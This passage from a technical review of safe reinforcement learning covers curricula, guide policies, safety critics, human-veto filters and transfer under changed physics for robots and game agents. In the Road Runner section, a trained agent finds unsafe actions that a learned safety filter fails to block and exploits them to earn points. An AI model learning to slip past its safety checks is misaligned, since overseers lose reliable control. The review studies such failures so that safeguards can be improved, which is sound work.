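Some of the curriculum's advantage may also come from weak baselines. In a separate test on Level 1 of Reacher, changing a single setting that limits how far each update can move the policy raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 38 to 109. Better-tuned direct training might therefore close part of the gap at Level 3.

### Task order and extra training

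An agent trained with a curriculum could do better just because it trained for longer. CRAX rules this out by giving every method the same total number of steps. The curriculum agents trained only a third as much on Level 3 and still did better on three of the four tasks. In CISR, all the students in Frozen Lake also trained for the same number of steps, although this count excludes the steps used to learn the schedule.

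It is harder to tell whether the order matters or only the variety. The researchers did not test an agent that met all three CRAX levels in random order, which would have kept the variety the same. The closest comparison is CISR's bandit teacher, which chose from the same interventions for the same number of steps. Its students succeeded 57% of the time instead of 96%. The timing of the interventions clearly mattered, though the bandit also differed in how it made its choices.

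In *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary curriculum methods may generate tasks that cause safety violations during training, even when they speed up learning. Their method therefore puts safety first when choosing the early tasks, then shifts towards performance, and finally approaches the target tasks with equal weight on both.

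Another option is to keep the task and change how strict the constraints are. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, tighten the constraints gradually during training. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2023), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, got higher reward at deployment with their curriculum than by training under the strict constraints alone. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar advantage for a two-stage curriculum of rewards that include a constraint term. Because the constraints are looser early on, these methods suit the pretraining setting better than the target task.

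### A guide that explores without a reward

A curriculum requires the designer to know the final task. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, consider a designer who has a simulator or laboratory but doesn't yet know the task. This controlled setting signals unsafe interactions but gives no task reward. In their method, SaGui, a policy called the guide learns to explore there and later helps a new policy, the student, learn the target task.

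The guide learns to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ (δ(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)))], subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here δ is the distance between one state and the next, H is the entropy of the policy (how varied its actions are), α is a weight, c is the cost of unsafe interactions and d is the safety limit. In the experiments, δ was the distance the robot moved in one step. A guide trained for entropy alone was also safe but covered less ground, because random actions tend to cancel out. Distance is a crude measure of exploration, since a robot driving in circles would also score well.

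Yang and colleagues prove that the guide remains safe on the target task under three conditions. The two tasks must have the same actions, and the target's safety limit must be at least as high as the limit in pretraining. The third condition is that if two target states differ only in what the guide can't observe, such as the position of the goal, every action must have the same expected future cost in both.

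As written, the third condition covers every policy on the target task. This is too strong, because a policy that drives straight to the goal may cross a hazard for one goal position but not another. However, the proof needs the condition only for policies that ignore the goal, like the guide. For these policies, the condition is reasonable as long as the goal affects neither the physics nor the costs. The proof doesn't cover changes in physics, which a later, robust version of the guide is meant to handle.

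### How the guide helps the student

The guide affects both what the student learns and who acts. The student maximises its task reward plus

β log π_guide(a|s)

where π_guide(a|s) is the probability that the guide would take the student's action. The weight β is the Lagrange multiplier for the safety limit, so, like SQRL's ν, it rises while the student is too risky. Suppose the guide would take one action with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01. At β = 1, the second action costs the student 3.9 more in reward, but at β = 0.1 the difference is only 0.39. The student thus imitates the guide while it is unsafe and becomes more independent as it improves.

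The student starts every episode in control, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe interaction until the episode ends. Unlike a handover based on a safety critic, this one happens only after a violation. It makes sense if the agent is allowed several minor violations per episode, but it would be useless for a robot that breaks the first time it falls.

The student also learns from the guide's actions, which can distort its training if the two policies are very different. SaGui therefore weights each recorded step by the student's probability of taking the action, divided by the probability under the policy that took it. It keeps this weight between 0.1 and 2.

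Yang and colleagues tested SaGui on three simulated navigation tasks with limits of 5, 8 and 25 on the cost per episode, in 10 runs each. Only SaGui and a method called EGPO stayed within the limits throughout training. EGPO had the advantage of an expert that could already perform the target task, but the policy it trained was still unsafe without the expert.

They also tested SaGui with parts removed in the simplest task. When only the student acted, it exceeded the limit early in training but eventually became safe. When only the guide acted, training was safe, but the student never learned a good, safe policy. Replacing the adaptive weight β with a fixed or steadily shrinking one made learning slower but no less safe. The handover therefore kept early training safe, while the imitation term mainly sped up learning.

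A more gradual handover worked less well. The guide acted most of the time at first, then less often on a fixed schedule, whether or not the student was ready. This method failed to keep training safe on the two harder tasks.

The evaluation does not count the guide's training, but two of the comparison methods were also pretrained with the same reward for movement and then continued training on the target task. They were no safer than the same methods without pretraining, and in some cases did worse. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain SaGui's safety. SaGui had to keep the guide as a separate policy, because an agent that starts as a copy of a safe policy can quickly become unsafe when the reward changes.

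SaGui transfers only a policy. Training the guide also produces a critic that estimates future cost, but the student learns a new critic from scratch. A designer could keep the old critic and use it to hand control to the guide before the first violation. Yang and colleagues suggest combining their guide with recovery or shielding methods, but they do not test the combination.

### Lane changing with a fallible teacher

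A safe guide policy can still choose actions that suit the new task poorly. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*. Their method, SRATRL, extends the same approach to changing lanes on a simulated motorway. The teacher learns in a simpler traffic setting, where it earns reward only for moving. In the target task, the student has to reach the rightmost lane quickly without a collision.

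The cost is 0 if the time gap to nearby vehicles is at least 1.2 seconds, and rises towards 1 as the gap shrinks. At 20 metres per second, a distance of 12 metres is a gap of 0.6 seconds and has a cost of 0.5. When the cost exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. This can be early enough to prevent a crash, since the cost rises before a crash happens.

After each training period, SRATRL updates the threshold:

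τ ← τ + 0.5 (r* − r)

Here r is the recent share of steps on which the teacher was driving, and r* is a reference rate, which gave the best results at 5%. At that setting, if the teacher drives 15% of the time, τ falls by 0.05 and the teacher steps in sooner. If it drives less than 5% of the time, τ rises and the student gets more freedom. This rule pushes the rate away from 5%, towards either close supervision or very little. A lower threshold leads to more interventions, which lower the threshold further, and the opposite happens below 5%.

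The student learns from the teacher through the same imitation term as in SaGui. SRATRL also gives less weight to teacher actions that the student is unlikely to take, to limit negative transfer (harm from unsuitable prior knowledge). For example, if the teacher takes an action with probability 0.8 and the student would take it with probability 0.2, the weight is 0.25. This can make the student less safe when the unlikely action is one that would get it out of danger and that it has not yet learned.

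Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the reward earned by teacher and student together can differ from the teacher's own. With their discount of 0.99 and five actions, the bound is smaller than the largest possible difference only if the teacher accounts for more than about 99.4% of the control. The bound concerns reward and does not guarantee safety.

In medium traffic, the results after 500,000 steps were:

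| Method | Crash rate | Average cost | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRATRL | 1% | 0.11 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 3% | 0.84 | 20.5 |
| EGPO | 3% | 0.60 | 20.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, no teacher | 5% | 0.68 | 20.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, no teacher | 8% | 1.69 | 20.8 |
| Teacher alone | 1% | 0.25 | 18.8 |

The fine-tuned teacher is the fairest comparison because it had the same kind of pretraining. SRATRL's much lower cost again suggests that how the pretraining is reused matters, not just the extra experience. The difference in crash rates is less certain because each trained policy drove only 100 test episodes.

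The strongest evidence of negative transfer comes from removing the adaptive threshold, the imitation term and the weighting together. With only a fixed rule for when the teacher steps in, the student crashed in 39% of test episodes, far more often than the methods without a teacher. Removing only one part led to crash rates between 2% and 6%.

Huang and colleagues also tested the policies among vehicles that followed paths recorded on an American motorway. SRATRL crashed in 9% of episodes, compared with 10% for the fine-tuned teacher and 15% for PPO-Lagrangian, so it lost most of its advantage over fine-tuning. The replay may have caused some of these crashes, because a recorded car cannot brake when the agent pulls in front of it.

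## Critics trained on recorded failures and human judgements

A safety critic can also learn from failures that someone else supplies. Recovery RL trains its critic on failures staged before the agent starts its task. Other methods use a person's judgements about which actions are dangerous, or logs from earlier operation. This spares the agent much of the trial and error, but the critic then depends heavily on what the data contain.

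### Staged failures in Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues produced the failures with simple hand-written controllers. In the navigation tasks, where hitting a wall or obstacle counts as a failure, they placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In Object Extraction, a simulated gripper has to lift a red block without toppling any of the blocks around it. The researchers guided the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to its movements once it was close, which made it likely to knock something over. The recordings don't need to show the task succeeding, so data from other tasks in the same environment would also work.

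The critic and the recovery policy both train on these recordings. The model-free recovery policy is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest critic value. The model-based version learns to predict the next state, simulates many sequences of actions, and picks the sequence with the lowest total critic value. Both versions use two copies of the critic and take the higher estimate to guard against underestimating danger.

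For the task policy, a handover is in effect a change in the dynamics, because proposing a dangerous action leads to whatever state the recovery policy reaches. Relabelling the recorded transition with the proposed action is consistent with these dynamics. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left out the relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

The Recovery RL paper compared its method with five earlier safety methods on six simulated tasks, with 10 runs each. The score was the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of failures plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method, although only its model-based version did so well on the two block-lifting tasks. When failures are rare, a small difference in their number can produce a large ratio between scores. For example, an agent with 99 successes scores 100 if it has no failures and 50 if it has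 one.

SQRL, one of the five methods, received the same recordings and critic training as Recovery RL, but used the critic to mask actions and add a penalty. The comparison therefore tests how best to use a pretrained critic, and the results favour handing control to a recovery policy. The comparison isn't quite even, because Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the safety discount and threshold for Recovery RL, then used the same values for the other methods. They also took SQRL's penalty weight from a different method.

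### What the pretraining contributes

Unlike SQRL's experiments, Recovery RL's test on Object Extraction included a critic that had not been pretrained. Skipping pretraining hurt results far more than turning off later updates did. However, the test removed pretraining from the critic and the recovery policy together, so either could account for most of the benefit.

Recovery RL still worked well with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000, and its performance dropped noticeably only with fewer than that. In the full dataset, 363 of the 20,000 transitions contain a failure, so a sample of 1,000 would include only about 18. This may have been enough partly because the recordings were staged to show what goes wrong near the red block, which the gripper must approach to do the task.

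The recordings also come from the environment in which the agent later works, with the same blocks and physics. The study therefore shows that a critic can transfer to a new task in the same environment, but not that it can transfer to a different environment. Its failure counts also leave out the staged failures. That is fair if someone can stage them gently, but a designer who must never topple the blocks could not collect this dataset.

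Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when the agent failed.

| Task | Recorded transitions | With a failure | Later failures during recovery, model-free | Later failures during recovery, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 95% | 98% |
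| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% | – |

In most of the failures in the mazes and the basic block task, the critic flagged the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the critic's warnings could be used to call a person for help instead. But these failures also include cases where the warning came too late for a person to do much. With their maze settings, a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, the critic flags an action that leads to certain failure only if the failure is at most two steps away.

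*SafeExplorer* (2026) suggests detecting a weak recovery policy before the task begins by starting it in near-failure states and measuring how often it prevents the failure. For a simulated two-legged walker, this rate predicted how well the policy would perform in use, but its training reward did not. A recovery policy for a four-legged robot was unreliable, probably because its training reward penalised the strong movements it needed to regain balance.

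### The surgical robot

The physical test used a da Vinci research robot, whose thin, cable-driven arms are expensive and imprecise. Using only small images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Over three runs, Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method. The test compared it with an agent that had no protection and one that used the critic only as a penalty, but not with SQRL's mask.

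None of the failures happened while the recovery policy was active. The critic had given every fatal action a value below the threshold, even though 11% of its training transitions contained a collision. The critic was therefore the weak part on the robot, the reverse of what happened in the mazes. The labels may have been part of the problem, since a second neural network detected collisions from the robot's joint readings. Any contact it missed would have entered the critic's training data as safe.

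### Better records and a measure of doubt

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) present a successor called FARL, which starts from a policy that can already do the task and improves it by further practice. In simulation, they recorded failures by adding noise to that policy, so the recordings resemble the mistakes it is likely to make later. For the physical experiments, a person steered a robot arm by remote control into the failures it would probably encounter, and also recorded successes and recoveries. These recordings took 30 to 60 minutes per task in total.

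FARL's critic uses a learned model to simulate the next few steps under the task policy and adds up the predicted failures. Both the critic and the recovery policy stay frozen during practice because there would be too few new failures to learn from. Compared with the same learning algorithm without protection, FARL reduced failed episodes by an average of 44% on four simulated tasks. On three physical tasks, it reduced the number of failed state-action pairs over 50 episodes by 73%, though one long failure can count several times in that measure.

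Replacing this critic with the kind used in Recovery RL increased failures by between 14% and 92%. The largest increase was in a task with a rolling ball, where a small change in the kick has a large effect later. The smallest increase was much less than the variation between runs. Even with the better critic, there were still many failures, between 879 and 3,393 failed episodes per task over a million simulated steps.

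Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a critic that also estimates its own uncertainty. It outputs four numbers: a risk estimate m (on a transformed scale), and ν, α and β, which describe how much evidence there is for m. The uncertainty about m is

β / (ν(α − 1))

For example, if α = 3 and β = 1, strong evidence (ν = 10) gives an uncertainty of 0.05 and weak evidence (ν = 0.5) gives 1. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. An action with a low estimated risk can still trigger a handover if the recordings contain nothing like it.

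SEVI reduced unsafe events by 13% to 57% compared with a recovery method that lacks the uncertainty estimate, in two simulated tasks and one where a physical robot plugs in a USB connector. This supports the suggestion by Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues to treat uncertainty as a form of risk. However, a network produces the uncertainty estimate, and training can correct it only on recorded data. Shithil and Liu do not claim that the method eliminates failures.

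### Learning from a person's vetoes

A person can watch the agent and stop it just before a failure, instead of staging failures. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari video games. One of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would have caused a catastrophe. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the researcher's decisions and supervised the agent for the rest of its training.

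Unlike a safety critic, the Blocker has no recursion. It only predicts whether a person would veto the current action, so any foresight has to come from the person. Saunders and colleagues therefore chose catastrophes that the player can still avoid at the last moment. These were moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

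Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. Saunders and colleagues then used the Pong Blocker on agents it had not been trained with, including some with different networks and one with a different learning algorithm. They also tested it on an agent that had previously been rewarded for causing the catastrophe. The Blocker stopped every attempt, and all the agents still mastered the game.

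This is a strong result for transfer to new agents, especially to one that starts by seeking out what the Blocker is meant to prevent. But few concepts would be easier to transfer, because the rule concerns the position of one paddle on an otherwise unchanged screen.

The Pong experiments also show why a filter may have to stay in place permanently. After the supervised phase, another group of agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were no longer blocked, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues then measured how often a trained agent still attempted a catastrophe under supervision. It did so in about 1.2% of episodes while it was still learning and in 0.3% after it stopped learning. It made no attempts when it had stopped learning and always chose its most probable action. Agents that rarely experience a penalty seem to forget it and have to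 relearn it.

### When the agent finds a gap

The approach worked less well in Road Runner. Agents can exploit this game by dying at the right moment, which lets them repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer. That position looks unlike the others, which probably explains why the Blocker failed to block the agent there. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

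A learned filter can thus work for a long time and then fail because the agent has found unsafe actions that the filter doesn't block. The agent could find them without any information about the Blocker, because it tried many actions and training reinforced the ones that got through and earned points.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and trained the Blocker again. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. An unsupervised agent's rate was 0.005.

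Accurate labels matter so much partly because catastrophes are rare. The Pong data contain about 120 catastrophes in 20,000 observations. Mistakenly vetoing 1% of the safe actions would have added about 199 false catastrophes, more than the real ones. A missed veto can be worse, because the Blocker then learns to let a dangerous action through.

### The cost of a person's time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs as

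time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, human supervision took 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempted catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. Attempts were this frequent only because the agent was untrained. Once it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only about one in every 100,000 observations. Supervising an agent like that from the start would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimated time is at least a year.

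The safer the agent is at the start, the longer it takes to collect enough examples of danger. Staging failures avoids this problem. In the surgical robot's dataset, one transition in nine is a failure, and in Object Extraction's, one in 55 is. Saunders and colleagues likewise suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early on, while a person is still watching.

A person could also label behaviour after it has happened. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) learns a cost function from judgements of recorded behaviour, and uses it to train an agent with different dynamics or a different body without collecting new feedback. Much like the failure indicator, this function only identifies bad situations, so it should transfer more easily than a critic. However, each new agent has to learn again which actions lead to those situations, possibly by failing.

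### Unfamiliar levels

Pong looks the same in every game, so it can't show whether a Blocker detects a familiar danger in a new place. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested this in small grid worlds that follow the same rules but place the single goal and single lava square differently. The agents trained on a limited number of layouts, then had one attempt at each new layout without further learning. Entering the lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time was acceptable.

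The researchers trained every agent until it stopped improving on the training layouts. A standard agent still entered the lava on some new layouts, even after training on 1,000 of them. Two additions reduced catastrophes considerably, even with very few training layouts. One was a blocker, trained without human labels on a record of which actions had led into the lava. The other was an ensemble of nine separately trained agents, which acted on the average of their value estimates.

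With more than 100 training layouts, the agent with a blocker solved fewer new layouts than the standard agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker rejected too many safe actions. The episode ended if it rejected every action, so false alarms directly reduced the number of layouts solved. Solving fewer layouts is reasonable if lava stands for a serious accident, but a low catastrophe rate alone doesn't show that a blocker can recognise danger, because it may be rejecting safe actions too.

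The second test used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Agents trained on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Combining five agents slightly reduced catastrophes on new levels when they had trained on 10 levels, but hardly helped when they had trained on more. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a CoinRun agent may be doomed from the moment it jumps, several steps before it hits the lava, whereas in the grid world the fatal action comes only one step before.

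Disagreement among the five agents helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead when they had trained on only 10 levels. It was less useful ten steps ahead or with more training levels. A safety critic is designed to predict catastrophes that come several steps later, but Kenton and colleagues did not test one. Their CoinRun experiments also left out the blocker.

### Logs that make a critic too cautious

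Logs from ordinary operation are the easiest data to collect, but they contain few failures. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, explain why a critic trained on such logs can hinder an agent once it starts choosing its own actions. Their cost critic predicts an action's expected total cost rather than the probability of a first failure, but the same problem could affect a safety critic.

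The critic rates familiar actions as safe and unfamiliar ones as dangerous for two reasons. Most logged actions had no cost, so it gives familiar actions an estimated cost near zero. Algorithms that learn from fixed logs also deliberately raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, since the logs don't contain enough evidence to tell whether these are safe. An agent that relies on the critic will therefore stay close to the logged behavior, even if it could earn far more reward within its safety limit.

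The Marvel method retrains the pretrained critics before the agent starts to act. It keeps the policy fixed and uses the same logs, but drops the extra cost for unfamiliar actions. The critics then estimate the reward and cost that the policy would actually produce. An added term raises both estimates where the policy is uncertain.

In the BallCircle task, a ball earns reward for moving in a circle and has to keep its average cost per episode below 20. The policy learned from logs had a reward of 166 and a cost of 11. The agent ran three episodes per policy update.

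| Method | Reward after 100 updates | Cost | Reward after 500 updates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvel | 580 | 19.2 | 604 | 19.8 |
| Pretrained policy and critics, not realigned | 55 | 0.0 | 177 | 18.5 |
| No pretraining | 171 | 88.9 | 242 | 10.9 |

Pretraining without realignment prevented early violations, but the agent earned less reward than one trained from scratch. With realignment, the agent learned quickly and stayed within the limit at both points in the table.

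Chen and colleagues also checked whether the critic ranked actions in the right order by comparing its estimates with measured costs. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. For logged actions in BallCircle, realignment raised the cost critic's correlation from 0.17 to 0.83. For randomly chosen actions, it rose from −0.25 to 0.36 in BallCircle and from −0.24 to 0.13 in a second task. Even after realignment, the critic ranked actions poorly outside the logs, where a safety filter would be most useful.

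Realignment also encourages the agent to explore, and costs can jump when exploration begins. Marvel therefore adjusts the weight on cost with a PID controller, which responds to how far the cost is above the limit, how long it has been there, and whether it is still rising. A weight carried over from pretraining would not work. One algorithm learned a weight of about 1,500 from the logs, but the agent needed about 0.65 when it acted for itself.

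Marvel limits the average cost, so the agent may incur some cost in every episode. This suits a car that should use little fuel, but not a robot that breaks the first time it falls.

### Whether to keep the old critic

Chen and colleagues also tried starting Marvel's retraining from new, untrained critics in BallCircle, and the agent ended with a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51. Although the pretrained critics had been badly wrong, they contained useful information that retraining on the logs alone could not recover.

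This seems to conflict with the theorem that accompanies the method, but the theorem only covers the average error over the situations that the fixed policy visits. It bounds a critic's error after K rounds of retraining by a term that depends on the data plus γᴷ times the starting error. With γ = 0.99 and 500 rounds, less than 1% of the starting error remains, so the starting point should hardly matter in those situations. Two critics that give similar estimates there can still differ widely in other situations, which an agent soon reaches when it starts to explore. A new critic trained on mostly harmless logs may not learn to predict danger anywhere.

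The experiment replaced the reward critic as well as the cost critic, so it doesn't show which one mattered. Another test suggests the reward critic was at least as important. When Chen and colleagues realigned only the cost critic, the agent reached a reward of just 64.

Research on ordinary reward critics suggests the opposite. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, keep a pretrained policy but briefly train a new critic on the logs before the agent acts. Across eight groups of robot manipulation tasks, this mostly matched or beat keeping the old critic. On one puzzle, one algorithm's success rate rose from below 40% to about 70%. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) attributes the problem to the old critic's target, which is the value of the old policy rather than the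 value of the policy the agent is about to adopt.

A safety critic has the same problem, since its values also depend on the policy the agent follows afterward. But discarding it is riskier than discarding a reward critic, because a new safety critic may not be able to learn until the agent fails, while a new reward critic can learn from the agent's mediocre attempts.

*RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains robot hands by keeping a policy learned from logs as a guide and learning a new cost critic as the agent practises. At each step, the critic estimates the expected future cost of the guide's action and of the new policy's action. The agent takes the guide's action if its cost fits within what remains of the episode's budget and isn't much higher than that of the new policy's action. If the limit is 20 and the agent has already used 15 (ignoring discounting), the guide's action must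 have an expected cost of at most 5. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on this cost that grows with the critic's error, which is likely to be largest at the start, when the critic has been trained on little data.

### Failures missing from the record

Some logs contain no failures, so the failure indicator is 0 in every recorded transition. A critic that returns 0 everywhere then fits the data perfectly, and the recursion requires some additional information about failure. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this case by combining safe data with a description of the constraint.

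A critic's risk estimates also depend on who collected the data. If the logs come from expert drivers who take a corner at high speed and never crash, the critic will assign fast cornering a low risk. That is correct for the experts, but a beginner who relies on the critic may slide off the road. More logs from the same drivers would only reinforce the low estimate. Staged failures have a different bias. Steering a ball straight into the nearest wall shows a direct collision, but not how an agent might skid into the wall while turning.

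When a person blocks an action, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm, so the record contains only the person's prediction. A Blocker trained on an overcautious supervisor's decisions will be overcautious too, and checking it against the record won't reveal the problem.

Even when a failure is clear, someone may have to decide when the danger began. Some fall detectors for walking robots learn from labels that mark the time well before a fall as safe and the time just before it as unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) points out that moving either boundary changes which states count as dangerous, and therefore what the detector learns. It uses labels that rise gradually as the fall approaches, with one for every moment. The safety critic's recursion has a similar effect, depending on the safety discount.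 Thananjeyan and colleagues found that setting the discount too high spread high values so far from the obstacles that the critic could hardly tell safe places from dangerous ones.

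## Simulated experiments where the physics changes

Recovery RL's staged failures came from the same environment in which the agent later worked. If the physics changes, the same states still count as failures, but different actions lead to them. For example, if a running robot loses power in one leg, hitting its head on the floor is still a failure, but a stride that used to be safe may now lead to it, and a lopsided stride may be the only one that keeps the robot up.

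A change in physics is harder for a critic than a new task. A new task sends the agent to different states or gives it a different policy, so many of the old values stay roughly right. New physics can make the values wrong even in states that the pretraining data cover well. At a safety discount of 0.99, a 2% change in the dynamics can shift them by up to 0.66, according to the bound derived earlier. Srinivasan and colleagues tried only a mild change, giving the robot's feet more grip. Other researchers have made larger changes, most of which the robot cannot sense directly. Their methods differ mainly in what they adjust once the robot is in the new environment.

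### Training the critic to adapt

MESA, the method of Luo and colleagues, adjusts the critic itself using meta-learning, which trains a network on many related problems so that it can learn a new one from little data. In MESA, each problem is an environment with its own dynamics, but the states, actions and definition of failure are the same in all of them.

Let ψ be the critic's parameters and L its squared error on the recursion. For each training environment j, with dataset Dⱼ, MESA takes one ordinary training step:

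ψⱼ′ = ψ − α₁ ∇L(ψ, Dⱼ)

This inner update produces a temporary critic for that environment. The outer update then moves the starting point ψ to reduce the errors that remain after the inner step:

ψ ← ψ − α₂ Σⱼ ∇L(ψⱼ′, Dⱼ)

α₁ and α₂ are step sizes, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to ψ. Suppose the critic is wrong by 0.2 in two environments, and one inner step cuts the error to 0.02 in the first but only to 0.18 in the second. Ordinary training on the combined data would weight the two errors equally. The outer update mainly reduces the second error, because a little target data would fix the first.

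After pretraining, MESA trains the critic on a small dataset from the target environment, for 500 steps in most of the experiments, although the meta-learning prepares it for only a single step. MESA also trains a recovery policy on this dataset. The agent then learns its task as in Recovery RL, while the critic and the recovery policy keep learning from new data.

Luo and colleagues tested MESA on five simulated tasks. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that fails if its head hits the floor, and Ant is a four-legged robot that fails if its torso hits the floor.

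| Task | What differs between environments | Training datasets | Steps in each (with a violation) | Target steps (with a violation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Response to the controls | 20–25 | 10,000 (680) | about 100 (15) |
| Navigation 2 | Response to the controls | 20–25 | 10,000 (1,200) | about 200 (36) |
| Cartpole | Pole length, 0.4–0.8 in training and 1.0 in the target | 20 | 20,000 (4,500) | 1,000 (200) |
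| HalfCheetah | Which joint has no power | 4 | 400,000 (14,000) | 40,000 (2,400) |
| Ant | Which joint has no power | 3 | 400,000 (113,000) | 40,000 (11,200) |

MESA cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods, while the agent learned its task about as well. The advantage was largest on HalfCheetah and Ant. MESA was also compared with Recovery RL using a critic trained only on the target dataset. That comparison, which SQRL's experiments lacked, gives direct evidence that failures recorded under other physics can help a critic in a new environment.

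Another baseline was a single critic trained on the combined data from all the training environments, then fine-tuned on the target dataset. In the navigation tasks, it worked nearly as well as MESA. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because the safe region there hardly changes when the controls respond differently. A dead joint changes it a lot. For example, the correct value for the same stride might be 0 with a dead back joint and 0.6 with a dead front joint. The state doesn't include the fault, so a critic trained on both learns something like 0.3, which is wrong for both robots.

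On HalfCheetah, MESA did about as well with 10,000 target steps (ten episodes) as with the full 40,000, but noticeably worse with 5,000. It also beat the combined-data critic when the target robot's joints kept 50% to 95% of their power, although every robot in training had a completely dead joint. Luo and colleagues describe this as a larger change in dynamics. It is outside the training set, but a robot with a joint at 90% power is also close to a healthy one and probably easier to keep upright.

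The weak point is the source of the target data. Luo and colleagues collected them by running a random policy on the damaged robot and letting each episode continue after a violation. The HalfCheetah dataset therefore contains 2,400 steps in violation, although one long fall can account for many of them, and the reported violation counts exclude this stage. Luo and colleagues intend such data to represent accident logs from earlier deployments. That is reasonable for a fault that has happened before, but no such logs exist when a joint fails for the first time.

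### Moving the thresholds

In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) freeze every network on the target and adjust only two thresholds. They train a task policy and a recovery policy in a simulator with randomised friction, masses and motor strength. The recovery policy earns reward mainly for keeping the robot upright, and its training starts from states that the task policy tends to visit.

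Training the recovery policy also produces a value function, which predicts how well the policy will do from a given state. This value assumes that the recovery policy acts from now on, so it overstates the robot's safety if the task policy takes the next step. If control is handed over only when the value gets low, the handover may therefore come too late. For example, suppose a one-legged hopper is leaning forward at speed. The recovery policy could still steady it, so the value is 0.9, but one more fast hop would lower it to 0.4.

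Yu and colleagues correct this with a one-step safety estimator. They start the simulator in many states, let the task policy act once in each, and record the recovery policy's value in the next state. A network learns to predict that value from the original state, so for the leaning hopper it would return 0.4. A safety critic that takes the action as an input can serve the same purpose if it evaluates the task policy's proposed action. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' rule for starting a handover lacks this correction.

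The recovery policy takes over when the estimate falls below a threshold κ_task, and hands control back when it rises above a second threshold, κ_protect. With a single threshold, control often flipped back and forth and took the robot into states that neither policy knew. The best thresholds depend on the target, so Yu and colleagues search for them there:

1. Set both thresholds to 1, so that the recovery policy does everything.
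2. Lower κ_task a little after each trial until the robot fails once, then move it back one step.
3. Lower κ_protect in the same way until the robot fails again or the two thresholds meet.
4. Keep the thresholds that earned the most reward.

The search ends each phase at the first failure, so at most two trials can fail. But the algorithm as printed may keep thresholds from a trial in which the robot fell, if the robot earned enough reward before falling. It also tries each setting only once, so a setting under which the robot falls in a fifth of trials will usually pass.

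The tests moved three simulated robots from one physics simulator to another, added control delays of 8 to 50 milliseconds, and changed masses or the bounciness of the ground. A fourth robot, the four-legged A1, trained on a flat floor and then had to climb low steps with weaker motors. The table gives the average reward in the new environment.

| Robot | Randomised training only | Switching on the recovery policy's value | Switching on the one-step estimator | Bayesian search for thresholds | Failed trials in the Bayesian search |
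|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 402 | 1,081 | 1,701 | 2,093 | 7.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 290 | 1,390 | 1,402 | 1,537 | 9.2 |
| Walker2D | 1,000 | 1,383 | 1,656 | 1,947 | 9.3 |
| A1 | 475 | 1,246 | 1,282 | 1,616 | 10.3 |

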